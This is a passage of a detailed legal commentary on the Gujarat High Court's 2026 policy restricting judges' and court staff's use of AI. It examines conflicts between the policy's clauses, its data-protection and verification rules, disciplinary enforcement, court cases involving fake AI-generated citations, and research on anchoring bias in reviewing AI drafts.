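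Most of the Act takes effect on that same day. The government set three start dates, though the policy refers to the Act "as and when it comes into force", as if there were only one. The definitions and the provisions setting up the Data Protection Board, a regulator, have applied since 13 November 2025. Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give or withdraw permission to use their data, began a year later. The main duties, the rights of individuals and the penalties follow on 13 May 2027.

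Rijo (2026) reported in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* that the government had not announced any members of the Board by mid-November 2026. If a clerk pasted a litigant's file into a chatbot today, the Act would give the litigant no remedy.

Even after May 2027, the Act will require fairly little of courts. Section 17 exempts them from most of its duties when they need to process personal data for their judicial work. A court will not need anyone's consent for such processing, or have to tell a witness that her data has leaked. It will still have to take reasonable security measures, or face a penalty of up to 2.5 billion rupees, and it will be responsible for contractors who handle data on its behalf. One could argue that AI is never "necessary" for deciding a case, since judges managed without it until recently. If that argument were accepted,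 the full set of duties would apply.

For now, confidentiality depends mostly on the policy's own rules, which have bound court personnel since April 2026, regardless of how much of the Act is in force.

### Checks before use

Clause 10 applies to all AI-generated content. Before using a citation, statutory provision or legal proposition from an AI tool, the user must check it against the full text of the original judgment or statute. The word "proposition" extends this duty to statements of law that come without a citation. For example, if a chatbot's output includes the claim that a lease of several years needs registration, the judge must find the section of the statute that requires it.

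The rule on summaries probably changes working habits more. Under clause 10.3, an officer who relies on an AI summary must read the original document before acting on the summary. A summary of a 90-page judgment can help a judge decide what to read first, or serve as a reminder later, but it cannot replace reading the judgment. Arguably, a judge who discards a case because its summary looks irrelevant has also acted on the summary, though nobody could read every case a search returns.

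Clause 10.4 requires the person who verifies a machine translation to know the source language. Someone who knows only English can tell whether a translation from Gujarati reads well, but not whether it is accurate. Clause 10.5 requires "a responsible officer" to certify transcripts, which is looser than clause 7.4's requirement of a certificate from the judicial officer.

Clause 10.6 forbids users to present AI-generated text as their own original work in a court document unless they have substantially reviewed and edited it and taken personal responsibility for it. The High Court evidently expects some AI-written text to appear in court documents under a person's name. Clause 10.7 requires the responsible officer to document in the record when AI helped to prepare a research note, a legal brief or a bench memo (a note that prepares the judge for a hearing). This duty does not cover judgments,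 so a judge who had AI polish one need not disclose it.

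## Where do the bans and the permissions conflict?

The clearest conflict is over drafting. Clause 7.3 allows a judge to use AI to outline a judgment, correct the grammar of a draft order and improve its structure. Clause 8.1 bars AI from "order drafting" and "judgment preparation" with no exception, and outlining a judgment seems to be part of preparing it. A judge who does what clause 7.3 allows may therefore have committed misconduct under clause 12.

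Much of the conflict arises because clause 8.1 lacks the word "substantive" before "order drafting". Clause 3.1 includes it, and the two clauses otherwise state the ban in the same words in the copy on TaxGuru. The High Court may have dropped the word on purpose, since one would expect stricter wording in clause 8, but someone could just as easily have lost it while copying the rule from one clause to the other.

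Putting "substantive" back would not remove every doubt. In clause 3.1, the word may describe only "order drafting", or it may also describe the next phrase, "judgment preparation". If it describes only "order drafting", even clause 3.1 bars AI from all preparation of judgments, including outlines.

Research raises a similar problem. Clause 7.2 lets judges use AI for "statutory interpretation" and for preparatory work that supports adjudication, while clause 8.1 bars even indirect use in reasoning or in applying the law. Suppose a rent law protects tenants of a "building", and a tenant occupies a tin shed. A judge may ask AI what "building" means in the statute, because that is interpretation, but may not ask whether this shed is a building, because that is application. Yet if AI answers the first question by saying that any roofed structure counts, it has largely answered the second. Clause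 1.2 adds to the confusion by listing the interpretation of law among the tasks that belong exclusively to the human mind.

A smaller conflict concerns what legal assistants may use AI for. Clause 10.7 tells them to record when AI helped with a research note or a bench memo, which implies that they may use it for both. Clause 8.9 bars AI from drafting, correcting or summarising "any office note or submission". A memo that summarises the law for a judge in a pending appeal could fall under either clause, and the policy does not define any of these types of document.

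### What "notwithstanding" does

Clause 8 opens with "Notwithstanding any other provision of this Policy", which Indian lawyers call a *non obstante* clause. *Circumscribing Non Obstante Clauses* (Jain, 2023) describes such a clause as a kind of tie-breaker that makes its provision prevail over any conflicting provision that applies to the same situation. The phrase "subject to" instead makes a provision give way. Clause 7 is "subject to" clauses 9 and 10 but not clause 8, which does not need a mention because its opening words already make it prevail.

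On a literal reading, clause 8 prevails. Clause 8.1 bans the use of AI to draft orders or prepare judgments, so the permissions to outline a judgment or polish an order have no effect. The policy's tone supports this reading, since the High Court calls the policy "ultra-strict" in clause 1.1 and describes the bans in clause 8 as absolute. The literal reading is also easy to follow, because a judge who never uses AI on an order cannot break the drafting ban by accident.

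The alternative is to read the clauses together so that each keeps some effect, which Indian courts call a harmonious reading. "Order drafting" and "judgment preparation" would then mean composing the substance of a decision, and clause 7.3 would cover its form, such as grammar, headings and the order of paragraphs.

In a passage that Punjab Law Reporter reproduces, the Supreme Court of India held that a court must work out how far an override was meant to reach from the operative words that follow it. On that approach, the word "notwithstanding" in clause 8 does not widen the ban. Someone must first decide what "order drafting" covers, and the override matters only if the ban still conflicts with a permission.

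The nearest precedent that Jain discusses is *R.S. Raghunath v. State of Karnataka*, on recruitment to a state's public services. A general rule for all departments contained a clause overriding other rules, but an earlier special rule for one department was different. The Supreme Court voted two to one to let the special rule stand because it found no clear inconsistency between the two rules. The dissenting judge thought that courts should apply the override as written.

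By analogy, clause 7.3, on grammar and outlines, is the special rule and clause 8.1 is the general one. However, Karnataka's general rules included a provision that special rules would continue to apply. Clause 8 has no such provision, so the analogy only modestly supports the harmonious reading.

The policy's wording gives better support for a narrow reading of clause 8.1. Clause 8.2 forbids AI to "substantially influence" a finding, and clause 8.4 forbids it to "substantially compose" a judgment. Both thresholds would be pointless if clause 8.1 already banned every indirect use and all drafting. Clause 8.7 bans unverified AI-generated citations, which implies that a judge may use verified ones. Clause 8.9, which stops staff from fixing grammar with AI, lists "drafting" and "correcting" separately, so the drafters apparently did not think "drafting" included "correcting".

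Read literally, clause 8.1 also bans too much to be plausible. If "indirectly" covers an outline, it must also cover a search for precedents, since precedents shape a decision far more than headings do. But the High Court allows AI for legal research even in clauses 1.2 and 3, where it describes AI's role most narrowly. The literal reading therefore needs an exception for research, and it is then hard to explain why clause 7.3 should not get one too.

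The harmonious reading is therefore better, but it does not make every use under clause 7.3 safe, because an outline can affect the substance of a judgment. If AI proposes the heading "Was the notice valid?" when the real dispute is whether the tenant ever received it, the software has influenced what the judge will decide.

Chief Justice Sunita Agarwal of the Gujarat High Court discussed the policy at a judicial conference in Sikkim on 2 May 2026, and both sides could quote her. According to LiveLaw's *Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making 'Risky'* (2026), she said that the court had not adopted the policy to ban AI, and described it as a guarded start. She also said that letting AI influence a judge's reasoning was contrary to judicial independence, omitting clause 8.2's qualifier "substantially". A conference speech does not amend or officially interpret the policy.

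Other texts show that the middle position is easy to state. Bar and Bench reported that the instructions the same High Court enforced against tax officials in August 2026 allow AI output to assist an officer's reasoning but not to replace it. A Gujarat tax officer deciding a dispute may therefore openly use help that clause 8.1, read literally, denies to a judge.

Until the High Court clarifies the text, a careful judge has good reason to follow the literal reading, because losing some time is better than risking a disciplinary charge. But judges are also under pressure to save time. The *e-Committee Newsletter* (2025) of the Supreme Court's eCommittee reports that the Gujarat High Court has developed an index that ranks each judicial officer's monthly output against that of every colleague in the same grade.

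### How the press reported the ban

Some headlines suggested a wider ban than either reading supports. The Logical Indian's *No AI for Judges and Court Staff* is the most sweeping, though the article mentions that the policy allows AI for legal research and minor administrative tasks. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court bans use of AI by judges, court staff* limits the ban to "judicial work". This is closer to the text, but a judge's search for precedents is also judicial work, and clause 7.2 allows AI for that.

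News reports also differ over the word "substantive". ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026), an agency report, follows clause 8.1 and states that the court prohibited "order drafting". Prasad quotes clause 3.1, which includes "substantive". Two lawyers who read different reports could have disagreed about whether a judge may use AI on a routine order, and both could have cited the policy's wording.

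Scroll's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making* merges two clauses of the policy by applying the phrase "even if the output is reviewed by a judge" to the whole list of banned activities, including drafting orders. In the policy, similar words appear only in clause 8.4, which concerns composing judgments, final orders and binding rulings. Scroll then reports that judges may use AI to improve the language of drafts, without noting the tension with the ban. The Universidad de los Andes catalogue entry describes the ban as covering the "substantive drafting of judgments", which in effect reconciles it with the permission to improve language.

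### A narrow role and a long list

The High Court's general statements also conflict with its list of permitted uses. In clause 1.2 it allows AI "solely" for sharing out work among judges and for researching case law and legal principles, and in clause 3 it calls this "the narrowest conceivable role". Clause 7 lists 15 permitted uses, but only four clearly fit those purposes, three on research and one on distributing cases. The other 11 include translation, transcription, computer code and training presentations.

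The allocation of work probably features so prominently because the High Court was already measuring judges' work. The eCommittee's newsletter reports that in the annual transfers of May 2024, the court decided where to post judges mainly on the basis of the number of cases per judge and each judge's past output.

This conflict is easier to resolve than the one over drafting. The override in clause 8 covers only that clause's bans, and clauses 1.2 and 3 have no override. Clause 1.2 is part of the introduction, and clause 3 describes the narrow role as a "core philosophy" that the principles after it should reflect, so the specific permissions in clause 7 should prevail over both. A judge could still fairly ask why a court that considers "even marginal expansion" dangerous permitted so much.

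The word "solely" matters more for uses that appear in neither list. Agarwal suggested in Sikkim that AI could check newly filed cases for defects, which would save the registry much manual work. Clause 7 does not mention such checks and clause 8 does not ban them. The registry may not use AI for this if clause 1.2 is a rule, but if the clause is only an introduction, it probably may, as long as a person reviews the results and the software meets the confidentiality rules.

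### Which tools may a judge use?

Clause 1.2 allows research only with tools, mechanisms and standards "defined by the High Court" and describes other external tools as intolerable. Clause 9.2, however, permits general research with public tools, such as the free tier of any LLM. One could argue that clause 9.2 is a standard defined by the High Court, so a free chatbot is acceptable within its limits. That reading is a little strained, because a free chatbot is ordinarily an external tool. But clause 9.2 addresses public tools directly, so a judge who follows it should be safe.

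Tasks that involve a particular case need an enterprise tool approved under clause 9.3, but the High Court does not appear to have published a list of approved tools. Clause 5.4 names some chatbots, but only as systems the policy covers, not as approved tools.

The closest thing to an approval predates the policy. In 2023, according to India Legal, the High Court's registrar general announced a section of the court's website for Supreme Court judgments translated into Gujarati with AI. The acting chief justice and the judges on the court's IT committee had approved the section. The software is SUVAS, the Supreme Court's translation system, and there were 1,689 such translations by January 2025, according to the newsletter. The announcement covers only published judgments, not witness statements or unsigned orders.

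National pilot projects may eventually fill the gap. The Tribune reported in December 2025 that Indian courts were testing the research assistant LegRAA, the case-management platform Digital Courts 2.1 and PANINI, which helps judges dictate orders and judgments. It is unclear whether a Gujarat judge may use them for a pending case. If only courts can open them, they are not public tools in the policy's sense. But a court-run system may lack the data agreement with an outside provider that clause 9.3 requires. The eCommittee could settle this with a circular.

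A program that runs entirely on the court's own computers, such as an offline grammar checker, raises the same question. It sends no data outside the court, so the reasons for restricting public tools do not apply to it. But it also has no data agreement, because there is no provider to sign one.

### A bail application, step by step

Suppose a district judge is hearing a bail application from a man accused of a knife attack. The file contains the application, the prosecution's objections, the victim's injury certificate and a neighbour's statement to the police. The judge considers using AI for five tasks.

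| Task | Literal reading | Harmonious reading | Data rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding precedents | Banned, unless research is an exception | Allowed, with a check against the full text | Public tool for a general question only |
| Summarising the neighbour's statement | Banned | Banned | No public tool; no witness identity even in an approved tool |
| Outlining the order | Banned | Doubtful | Approved tool only |
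| Fixing the grammar | Banned | Allowed | Approved tool only, without the witness's identity or health data |
| Translating the order | Banned before signature, probably allowed after | Allowed, if someone who knows the language checks it | Approved tool only, with the same details removed |

To find precedents, the judge may ask a free chatbot how Indian courts treat bail when a trial is likely to be slow. If the judge adds that the accused has spent four months in custody after a knife attack, the question probably becomes case-specific, which clause 9.2 forbids even when no names are given. A literal reading of clause 8.1 would rule out even the general question, because the clause lists bail among the matters in which AI may play no part, and a precedent is useful here only because it may affect the result.

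Both readings rule out the summary. Clause 8.3 bans AI summaries of "depositions/testimony", which may not cover the neighbour's statement, because the neighbour has not testified yet and a judge at the bail stage usually works from police papers. But the same clause also bars AI from organising evidence and from any task that involves evaluating proof, and a summary picks out the parts of a statement that seem to matter. Nothing in clause 7 permits the summary. Replacing the neighbour's name with "Witness 1" would help with the data rules but would not resolve the conflict with clause 8.3.

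Clause 7.3 does not clearly permit a judge to use AI to outline a bail decision. It allows AI to polish the language of "draft orders, judgments, and opinions", but to generate an outline only for "a judgment or opinion", and a bail decision is an order. The High Court may have left out "order" by mistake, and a plain set of headings that would suit any bail application seems harmless. An outline that AI built from this file, with a heading such as "Risk of threats to the neighbour", would come much closer to the bail considerations that clause 8.1 puts off limits. The judge could not use a free chatbot even for the plain headings, because clause 9.2 limits public tools to general research and administrative tasks.

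The two readings differ most clearly on grammar correction. The judge has decided to refuse bail and written the reasons, and the software only corrects punctuation and verbs. Clause 7.3 is meant for this kind of work on the harmonious reading, but on the literal reading the work is part of drafting an order. The draft is also a document from a pending case, so the judge may not paste it into a public tool, including a word processor's AI function if the company behind it may store the text. The judge could give an approved tool the name of the accused, which clause 9.3 does not list, but not the neighbour's name or the details of the injury.

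Whether AI translation could count as drafting depends on when the judge signs the order. If the judge signs it in Gujarati and the registry then has it translated into English, the software drafts nothing, because the order already exists. If the judge writes notes in Gujarati and signs only the English version, the machine's sentences become the order, which a literal reader would call drafting. Clause 7.4 permits this as translation as long as the Gujarati text contained the full decision and a competent person checked the English.

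Publishing the order on the court's website would not make it permissible to enter it into a free chatbot. Clause 9.2 makes an exception for public documents, but clause 8.5 bars "unreported orders" as well as the parties' names. Most bail orders never appear in the law reports, even when anyone can read them online. Here the two provisions conflict, and the override in clause 8 gives priority to the stricter clause 8.5.

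Until the High Court approves a tool, the two readings will have much the same practical effect for this judge, except perhaps with software that never sends the text outside the building.

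## Who answers for a mistake, and how can a breach be found?

Under clause 11, whoever signs a document answers for everything in it, even if AI wrote the first version. Each judge is personally responsible for every order, judgment and observation issued in their name, and cannot delegate that responsibility or share it with a tool (11.1). Including observations extends the duty to the comments judges often make on matters they do not need to decide. For example, a remark that a police officer lied can damage the officer's career even if the order takes no action against them.

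Court officers are responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of any AI-generated content they use (11.2). Once a user signs or authenticates AI output, it becomes that user's "sole responsibility", and the user is liable for any errors or omissions in it (11.4). The clause makes no exception for careful review, so a judicial officer who certifies an AI transcript is liable for a wrong date in it even after checking it carefully.

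Under clause 11.5, blaming the tool is no defence to a finding of error, misconduct or professional negligence. If the Vijayawada judge had sat in Gujarat, her good faith would not have excused her, though it could presumably still have reduced her punishment.

Legal assistants, research associates and judicial assistants must make sure the judge knows that they used AI and which material came from it (11.3). Suppose a research associate asks a chatbot for precedents and puts an invented one in a memo without mentioning the chatbot, and the judge copies it into an order. The judge is solely responsible for the false citation because the judge signed the order. But the associate broke the duties to verify the citation and to tell the judge, and could face discipline. This is hard on a judge who had no reason to suspect AI, but a judge who could blame an assistant would have less reason to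 ask how the memo was prepared.

"Liable" in clause 11.4 probably refers mainly to discipline, because an internal policy cannot give litigants a new right to sue. The Judges (Protection) Act of 1985 also shields judges from most lawsuits and prosecutions over their judicial work, but lets governments and High Courts act against them.

### Misconduct under clause 12

Clause 12 treats a violation of any provision as misconduct, however minor and regardless of intent or harm. An assistant who forgets to record that AI helped with a memo commits misconduct, as does a judge who lets a chatbot decide a bail application. The Supreme Court's change of wording from "misconduct" to "a serious lapse" therefore matters less for a judicial officer in Gujarat, because using an unchecked AI-generated citation breaks clause 8.7 and is misconduct under clause 12.

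Discipline is in addition to any civil or criminal liability, including under the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's penal code. A clerk who used AI to forge a document in a case file could lose their job and be prosecuted for fabricating evidence.

The procedure depends on who broke the rule. The Gujarat High Court's website lists the state's judicial service rules, the court's own 2011 rules on conduct, discipline and appeals, vigilance rules, and separate rules for non-judicial staff. The AI policy is not on that list, which fits the view that it is a standing instruction. Interns and volunteers have no ordinary service rules, so the court could probably do little more than end their placements.

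Disciplinary cases against judges can take many years. The Gujarat High Court's *Amratlal Narendrabhai Vizoda vs State Of Gujarat* (2026) concerns a magistrate in Surat who was suspended in May 2008, during a vigilance inquiry. He was served with 12 charges in April 2009, including one that he had bought and sold vehicles without making the reports required by the state's civil service conduct rules. He challenged his dismissal in 2017, and the court ruled on 25 September 2026, more than 18 years after the suspension. LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Upholds Judge's Dismissal For Associating With Practicing Advocate* (2026) reports that the court upheld the dismissal and that the magistrate had accepted a phone from a practising lawyer and used it.

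The High Court takes a broad view of misconduct. Chatterjee reports in *Gujarat High Court upholds dismissal of judge over accommodation row* that it also upheld the dismissal of a senior civil judge for misconduct and insubordination in a dispute over accommodation that included an intemperate letter to the Chief Justice. Neither case involved AI, but a court that dismisses judges on such grounds would have little difficulty disciplining one for deliberately breaching the AI policy.

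By early December 2026 there were no public reports of disciplinary action under the policy. This is only weak evidence that everyone has complied, because eight months is a short time for an inquiry and the public often doesn't learn of one until the judge challenges the penalty in court.

A case from Karnataka suggests how such proceedings might start. The Federal's *Karnataka HC slams Bengaluru civil judge for citing fake SC rulings* reports that a High Court judge examining a civil judge's ruling on jurisdiction found that it cited Supreme Court judgments that did not exist. The High Court judge ordered a probe and recommended disciplinary action, and did not need an AI policy to do so. In Gujarat, the policy would mainly make such a charge easier to frame, because the High Court could cite a written rule.

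### Does the policy bind High Court judges?

The text reproduced by TaxGuru supports both answers. Clauses 3.1 and 4 refer to judges and to the High Court, and clause 5.1 introduces its list of covered people with "including", so the list need not be complete. The core bans in clauses 3.1 and 8.1 also apply regardless of who uses the tool, because they provide that AI "shall never be employed" for judicial reasoning. A judgment written by a chatbot would break that rule as clearly in the High Court as in a trial court.

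There is also evidence that clause 5.1 does not cover High Court judges. It refers to people working within the framework of the High Court's registry and the district judiciary, and the registry serves High Court judges but does not include them. The clause then lists "judicial officers", the term the High Court used for the magistrate in the Vizoda case. Prasad also describes the policy as applying to judicial officers and court staff, without mentioning High Court judges. If clause 5.1 does not cover them, they are not "users", and a few duties, such as the clause 10.6 duty not to pass off AI text as one's own, would not apply to them.

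On the better reading, the ban covers High Court judges' judgments, but the penalty does not apply to the judges. Clause 12 relies on service rules, which do not govern them. Under Articles 124, 217 and 218 of the Constitution, the President can remove a High Court judge only for proved misbehaviour or incapacity. Each house of Parliament must first support the removal by a majority of its total membership and by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A High Court policy cannot change that procedure or add a ground for removal.

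The recent case of Justice Yashwant Varma shows how much effort it takes to remove a judge. The Pioneer's *Explained* (2026) reports that nearly 200 members of Parliament asked for his removal after unaccounted cash was found at his official residence, where a fire had broken out in March 2025. A three-member committee reported in August 2026 that the charges were proved. By then he had resigned, and lawyers disagreed about whether Parliament could still remove him. It seems very unlikely that Parliament would go through this process because a judge had a chatbot write part of a judgment.

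A milder route is the in-house procedure that the Supreme Court adopted in 1997. Under it, a High Court's chief justice can receive complaints about the court's judges, as Ravi Shankar Prasad, then law minister, explained in a reply to the Parliament of India. Deccan Chronicle's *8,600+ Complaints Against Sitting Judges Since 2016* (2026) reports that the judiciary still handles such complaints itself, and that the Chief Justice of India's office received 8,639 complaints about sitting judges between 2016 and 2025. A chief justice could also speak to the judge privately or change the kind of cases the judge hears.

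The policy therefore places its heaviest burden on trial judges, who have the most cases and the least job security. The High Court has some reason to focus on them, because their orders make up most of the state's judicial work. But a High Court judgment is a precedent for every court below it, so an AI error in one could spread much further.

### How a breach could come to light

The policy relies mostly on people to report their own use of AI, under clauses 10.7 and 11.3. It has no general log of AI use, no audits, no duty to notify the parties and no method for detecting AI-written text. Kerala's policy requires courts to keep an audit of their AI use, and the Supreme Court's draft regulations would add a register of AI systems and an incident database.

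Even the duty to document is unlikely to help a litigant much. Clause 10.7 requires a note "in the record", but does not specify whether this means the case file, which parties can normally inspect, or the court's internal papers. A bench memo is normally for the judge alone, so if a note about AI stays with the memo, the parties may never see it.

In practice, AI use comes to light when someone makes a visible mistake. The usual sign is an invented citation, but leftover AI text is another. Bar and Bench's *P&H High Court sets aside GST notice which contained AI suggestions* describes a notice that tax authorities in Amritsar sent to the company SRO India. An annexure still contained AI suggestions for improving the draft. The Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside.

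Appeals are a less reliable safeguard than they may seem. *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026), a Supreme Court order of 2 September, concerns a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees that a customs official in Surat imposed for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown. The Gujarat High Court dismissed the trader's appeal on 20 January 2026, less than three months before it published its AI policy. At the Supreme Court, the trader's lawyers argued that AI had generated several of the legal authorities the official cited. The judges checked each one and found that some did not exist or had fake citations, and that some real judgments did not support the points for which the official cited them.

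Datta does not mention whether anyone had raised the citations before the High Court. If nobody had, the court's failure to notice is easier to understand, because judges usually concentrate on the points in dispute. The fake authorities in the Essel case also survived a first appeal. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India remarked that courts implicitly trust lawyers about precedents and that checking every one would be a hardship. An appeal court is likely to trust a lower court's citations at least as much.

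All these methods detect poor checking, so they would not catch a judge who has AI write a whole judgment, confirms that every citation is real and signs it. Such a judge has broken clause 8.4, which bans AI-composed judgments, but the judgment may contain no evidence of this.

Software that claims to detect AI-written text would be a poor basis for a misconduct charge. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every hundred human-written orders, a judge who wrote 300 orders a year without AI would come under suspicion three times, on average. Court orders may also be unusually hard to classify because judges reuse stock phrases and many orders are translations.

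Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not prove a breach by itself, because clause 7.3 lets a judge use AI to improve the language and structure of a draft. An order could contain AI-written sentences even if all its reasoning came from the judge. To prove a breach, an investigator would have to know what the judge had written before using the tool.

Earlier drafts, a word processor's version history or a chatbot account's log would be more useful, because they could show whether the reasons in the order came from the judge. In the Gujarat High Court's case against the Surat magistrate, the charges relied on phone records and bank statements, so its investigators are used to this kind of evidence. But the AI policy does not require anyone to keep drafts or chat logs, and it gives no power to inspect a personal phone or laptop. A judge who used a private account at home could delete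 the conversation.

Requiring judges to save their own drafts before using AI to polish them would take almost no effort. It would also protect honest judges, who now have no easy way to prove that the reasoning was theirs.

### What a litigant can do

A litigant who suspects that AI wrote an order should first check whether each cited case exists, contains the quoted paragraph, and supports the point for which the judge cited it. Half of the citations in the Essel order led to real judgments, so they would have passed a quick search.

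If an authority cited in an order turns out to be fake, the litigant has a strong argument for getting the order set aside. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India put the threshold at "an iota" of hallucinated material. The litigant can raise this on appeal or, where no appeal is available, may be able to petition the High Court under Article 227. The losing side in the Vijayawada case filed such a petition, according to ApniLaw.

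A successful challenge usually leads to a new hearing rather than a final win. The Supreme Court revived the diamond trader's penalty proceedings and sent them to a different officer of the same rank. It left any action against the first officer to the authority that had appointed him. Joshi's *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* reports a similar outcome for a customs order against Quanta Logistics, after officials themselves agreed to withdraw the order and decide the matter again.

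A litigant is in a much weaker position if every citation is genuine. The Supreme Court said in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* that its ruling has no bearing on the "rightful use of AI". Because the policy bans AI drafting in Gujarat, a litigant could argue that such use is not rightful. But clause 12 provides for action against whoever broke the rule, and the policy does not make the resulting order invalid. An appeal court might well be reluctant to undo a correct and properly reasoned decision because the judge used AI to write it.

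Litigants usually do better to challenge an order's reasons than its authorship. An order that ignores the main argument, describes evidence nobody gave or decides a question nobody raised is open to appeal, whoever wrote it. Such faults may also lead the higher court to ask the judge for an explanation, as the Andhra Pradesh High Court did in the Vijayawada case. Litigants cannot easily compel an explanation themselves.

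A litigant can also complain to the High Court in its administrative role, which could lead to an inquiry against a judicial officer. This would not change the order or pause the time limit for an appeal. A complaint based only on a suspicious writing style is unlikely to succeed, and a losing party who makes one may simply seem resentful of the result.

### The Faiz Enterprise case

The clearest example of enforcement in Gujarat since April 2026 involved a tax officer, whom the policy does not cover. Taxo.online's *GST Cancellation Order Based on AI-Generated Non-Existent Case Laws Set Aside* (2026) describes the case. On 15 December 2025 a state tax officer in Surat cancelled the goods and services tax (GST) registration of a firm, Faiz Enterprise. In March 2026 the department refused the firm's request to restore it, and on 25 May the firm lost an appeal within the tax system. That appeal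 left the officer's order in place despite its faulty citations, as in the Essel case.

The firm then went to the High Court and challenged three of the judgments the officer had cited. One, *State of Gujarat v. Aarbee Structures*, did not exist. The officer had attributed the other two to the High Courts of Madras and Calcutta, but their citations were wrong and their reasoning did not apply to the dispute (Kanoi, 2026, *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments*). On 13 August the judges said that the officer seemed to have relied exclusively on AI-generated case law, and warned that he might have to appear in person.

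On 18 August the department's Additional Commissioner responded by issuing instructions on AI to tax officers across the state. Two days later the officer came to court with an affidavit apologising unconditionally. Bar and Bench reported that he admitted using AI to draft the order and said he was on probation and lacked experience. He had since attended a training course on using AI for such work.

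The state told the court it would reconsider the case. The court then set aside everything from the October 2025 notice to the appeal decision, and directed the department to start again with a fresh notice, consider the firm's defence and give reasons. By then the firm had spent eight months under a cancellation order that relied on a case nobody could find. Taxo.online dates the judgment 22 August, while Bar and Bench gives 20 August, the day of the officer's apology.

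The instructions of 18 August are in some respects stricter about citations than the court's policy. A tax officer must confirm AI-suggested authorities in primary official sources and check that each judgment is still good law. If an AI tool paraphrases a judgment's reasoning, the officer must find the original paragraph and reproduce it. The officer must also give reasons for rejecting any decision the taxpayer cites. This last rule guards against one-sided research, which can mislead even when every citation is real.

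The High Court made the department's internal instructions part of its order, giving them the force of a judicial direction, and warned that any violation would be contempt of court. A tax officer who ignores them could in principle face a fine or imprisonment under the Contempt of Courts Act, whereas a trial judge who breaks the AI policy faces service discipline. But civil contempt requires wilful disobedience, so an officer who carelessly missed a fake citation might not be liable.

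The judges could act because the High Court's judicial powers reach officials it does not employ, but only when someone brings a case. These powers don't help a small trader who cannot afford a High Court petition or who never checks the citations. The August order's direction applies only to the state's tax authorities, whereas the officials in the Marhabba and diamond cases worked for the central government. JurisHour's *CGST Commissioner Relied On AI Generated Case Laws Without Reading Actual Judgements* reports that in February a bench including Justice A.S. Supehia, who also sat in the Faiz case, saw a need for directions to quasi-judicial authorities generally.

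The officer had admitted using AI to draft the order, which the High Court forbids its own judges to do even if they review the text. But the instructions the court adopted do not ban AI drafting.

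## Why forbid an AI draft that a judge will review?

Under clause 8.4, judges, unlike the tax officers, may not use an AI draft even if they review it. This is the policy's most contestable choice, because the High Court otherwise relies heavily on human review to make AI use safe.

In the text on TaxGuru, the High Court gives no argument specifically against reviewed drafts. Chief Justice Sunita Agarwal came closer to one in her Sikkim speech of 2 May 2026. According to LiveLaw, she said the aim was to protect public trust and keep decision-making from becoming vulnerable, not to prohibit AI. She said AI that consistently meets expectations is a bigger risk than the wrong answers everyone worries about, because judges slowly stop checking it and independent thought erodes.

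Her argument differs from the usual one about fake citations. Better software would produce fewer of them, but it would worsen the problem she describes, since people have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right.

The full case for the ban has four steps: a draft influences the judge who reads it; a busy judge ends up simply approving it; written reasons should record how the judge reached the decision; and the parties are owed a decision by a person who can answer for it. Experiments can test the first two, which are claims about behaviour. The other two depend mostly on one's view of what judging is.

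### The influence of a first draft

People who see a suggested answer first tend to stay too close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. For example, a judge who would have awarded an injured cyclist 400,000 rupees might award 600,000 after reading a draft that proposed 800,000. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, could add to the effect.

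*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 150 people in Spain. Each participant read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave its own rating, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and half gave their own first. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating.

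Only 25 of the 150 participants who saw the wrong rating agreed with it, while 58 gave the correct answer and 67 chose "medium". The AI mostly made people unsure of something they could have worked out for themselves. Its correct ratings did help. Of those who saw them first, 63.2% were right in both of the first two cases, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone.

Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with nine cases and 260 Spanish speakers from several countries. They concluded from both experiments that wrong AI ratings made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the rating before judging.

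The participants were lay people who read a few short statements, while a judge has legal training and hears both sides. But training does not seem to remove anchoring. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) lists several studies of anchoring, confirmation bias and hindsight bias in jurors and professional judges. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, describes a study in which anchoring and framing influenced the decisions of 167 US federal magistrate judges. This research makes it likely that a draft would anchor a judge, but none of the studies gave judges a complete draft judgment, so they don't show how large the effect would be.

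It also supports a narrower rule than clause 8.4. If the harm comes from seeing the AI's answer too early, the High Court could let judges use AI to write up decisions they had already made. Deciding first did not fully protect the participants in the Spanish experiment, whose accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2% after they saw the wrong rating. But a program that drafts from the judge's own conclusion doesn't suggest a different verdict, so the danger should be smaller.

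Clause 8.4 also forbids this use, but clause 7.3 lets AI produce an outline, which a judge would normally read before writing anything. The outline may therefore anchor the judge's thinking more strongly than some of the text that the policy bans.

### Review under time pressure

In *Bench and Bot*, a commentary on Kerala's policy, Jhalnia argues that judges may review AI output carefully at first and then come to depend on it, until review becomes "mere ratification". This is easy to imagine in Gujarat's overloaded lower courts.

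Some of the best evidence on hurried review comes from a court where attorneys checked cases by hand. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. Each had ended in a default judgment, which is a ruling for the claimant, usually because the defendant never responded. The court's attorneys had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements in files that averaged 55 pages.

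The audit found that 4% of the judgments had defects that should have prevented their entry, and 10% awarded too much money. More worryingly, in a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, six had major defects, but the court rejected none on the requirements in the audit. The reviewers in effect saw one party's version of the case with nobody to contest it, much as a judge reviewing an AI draft would.

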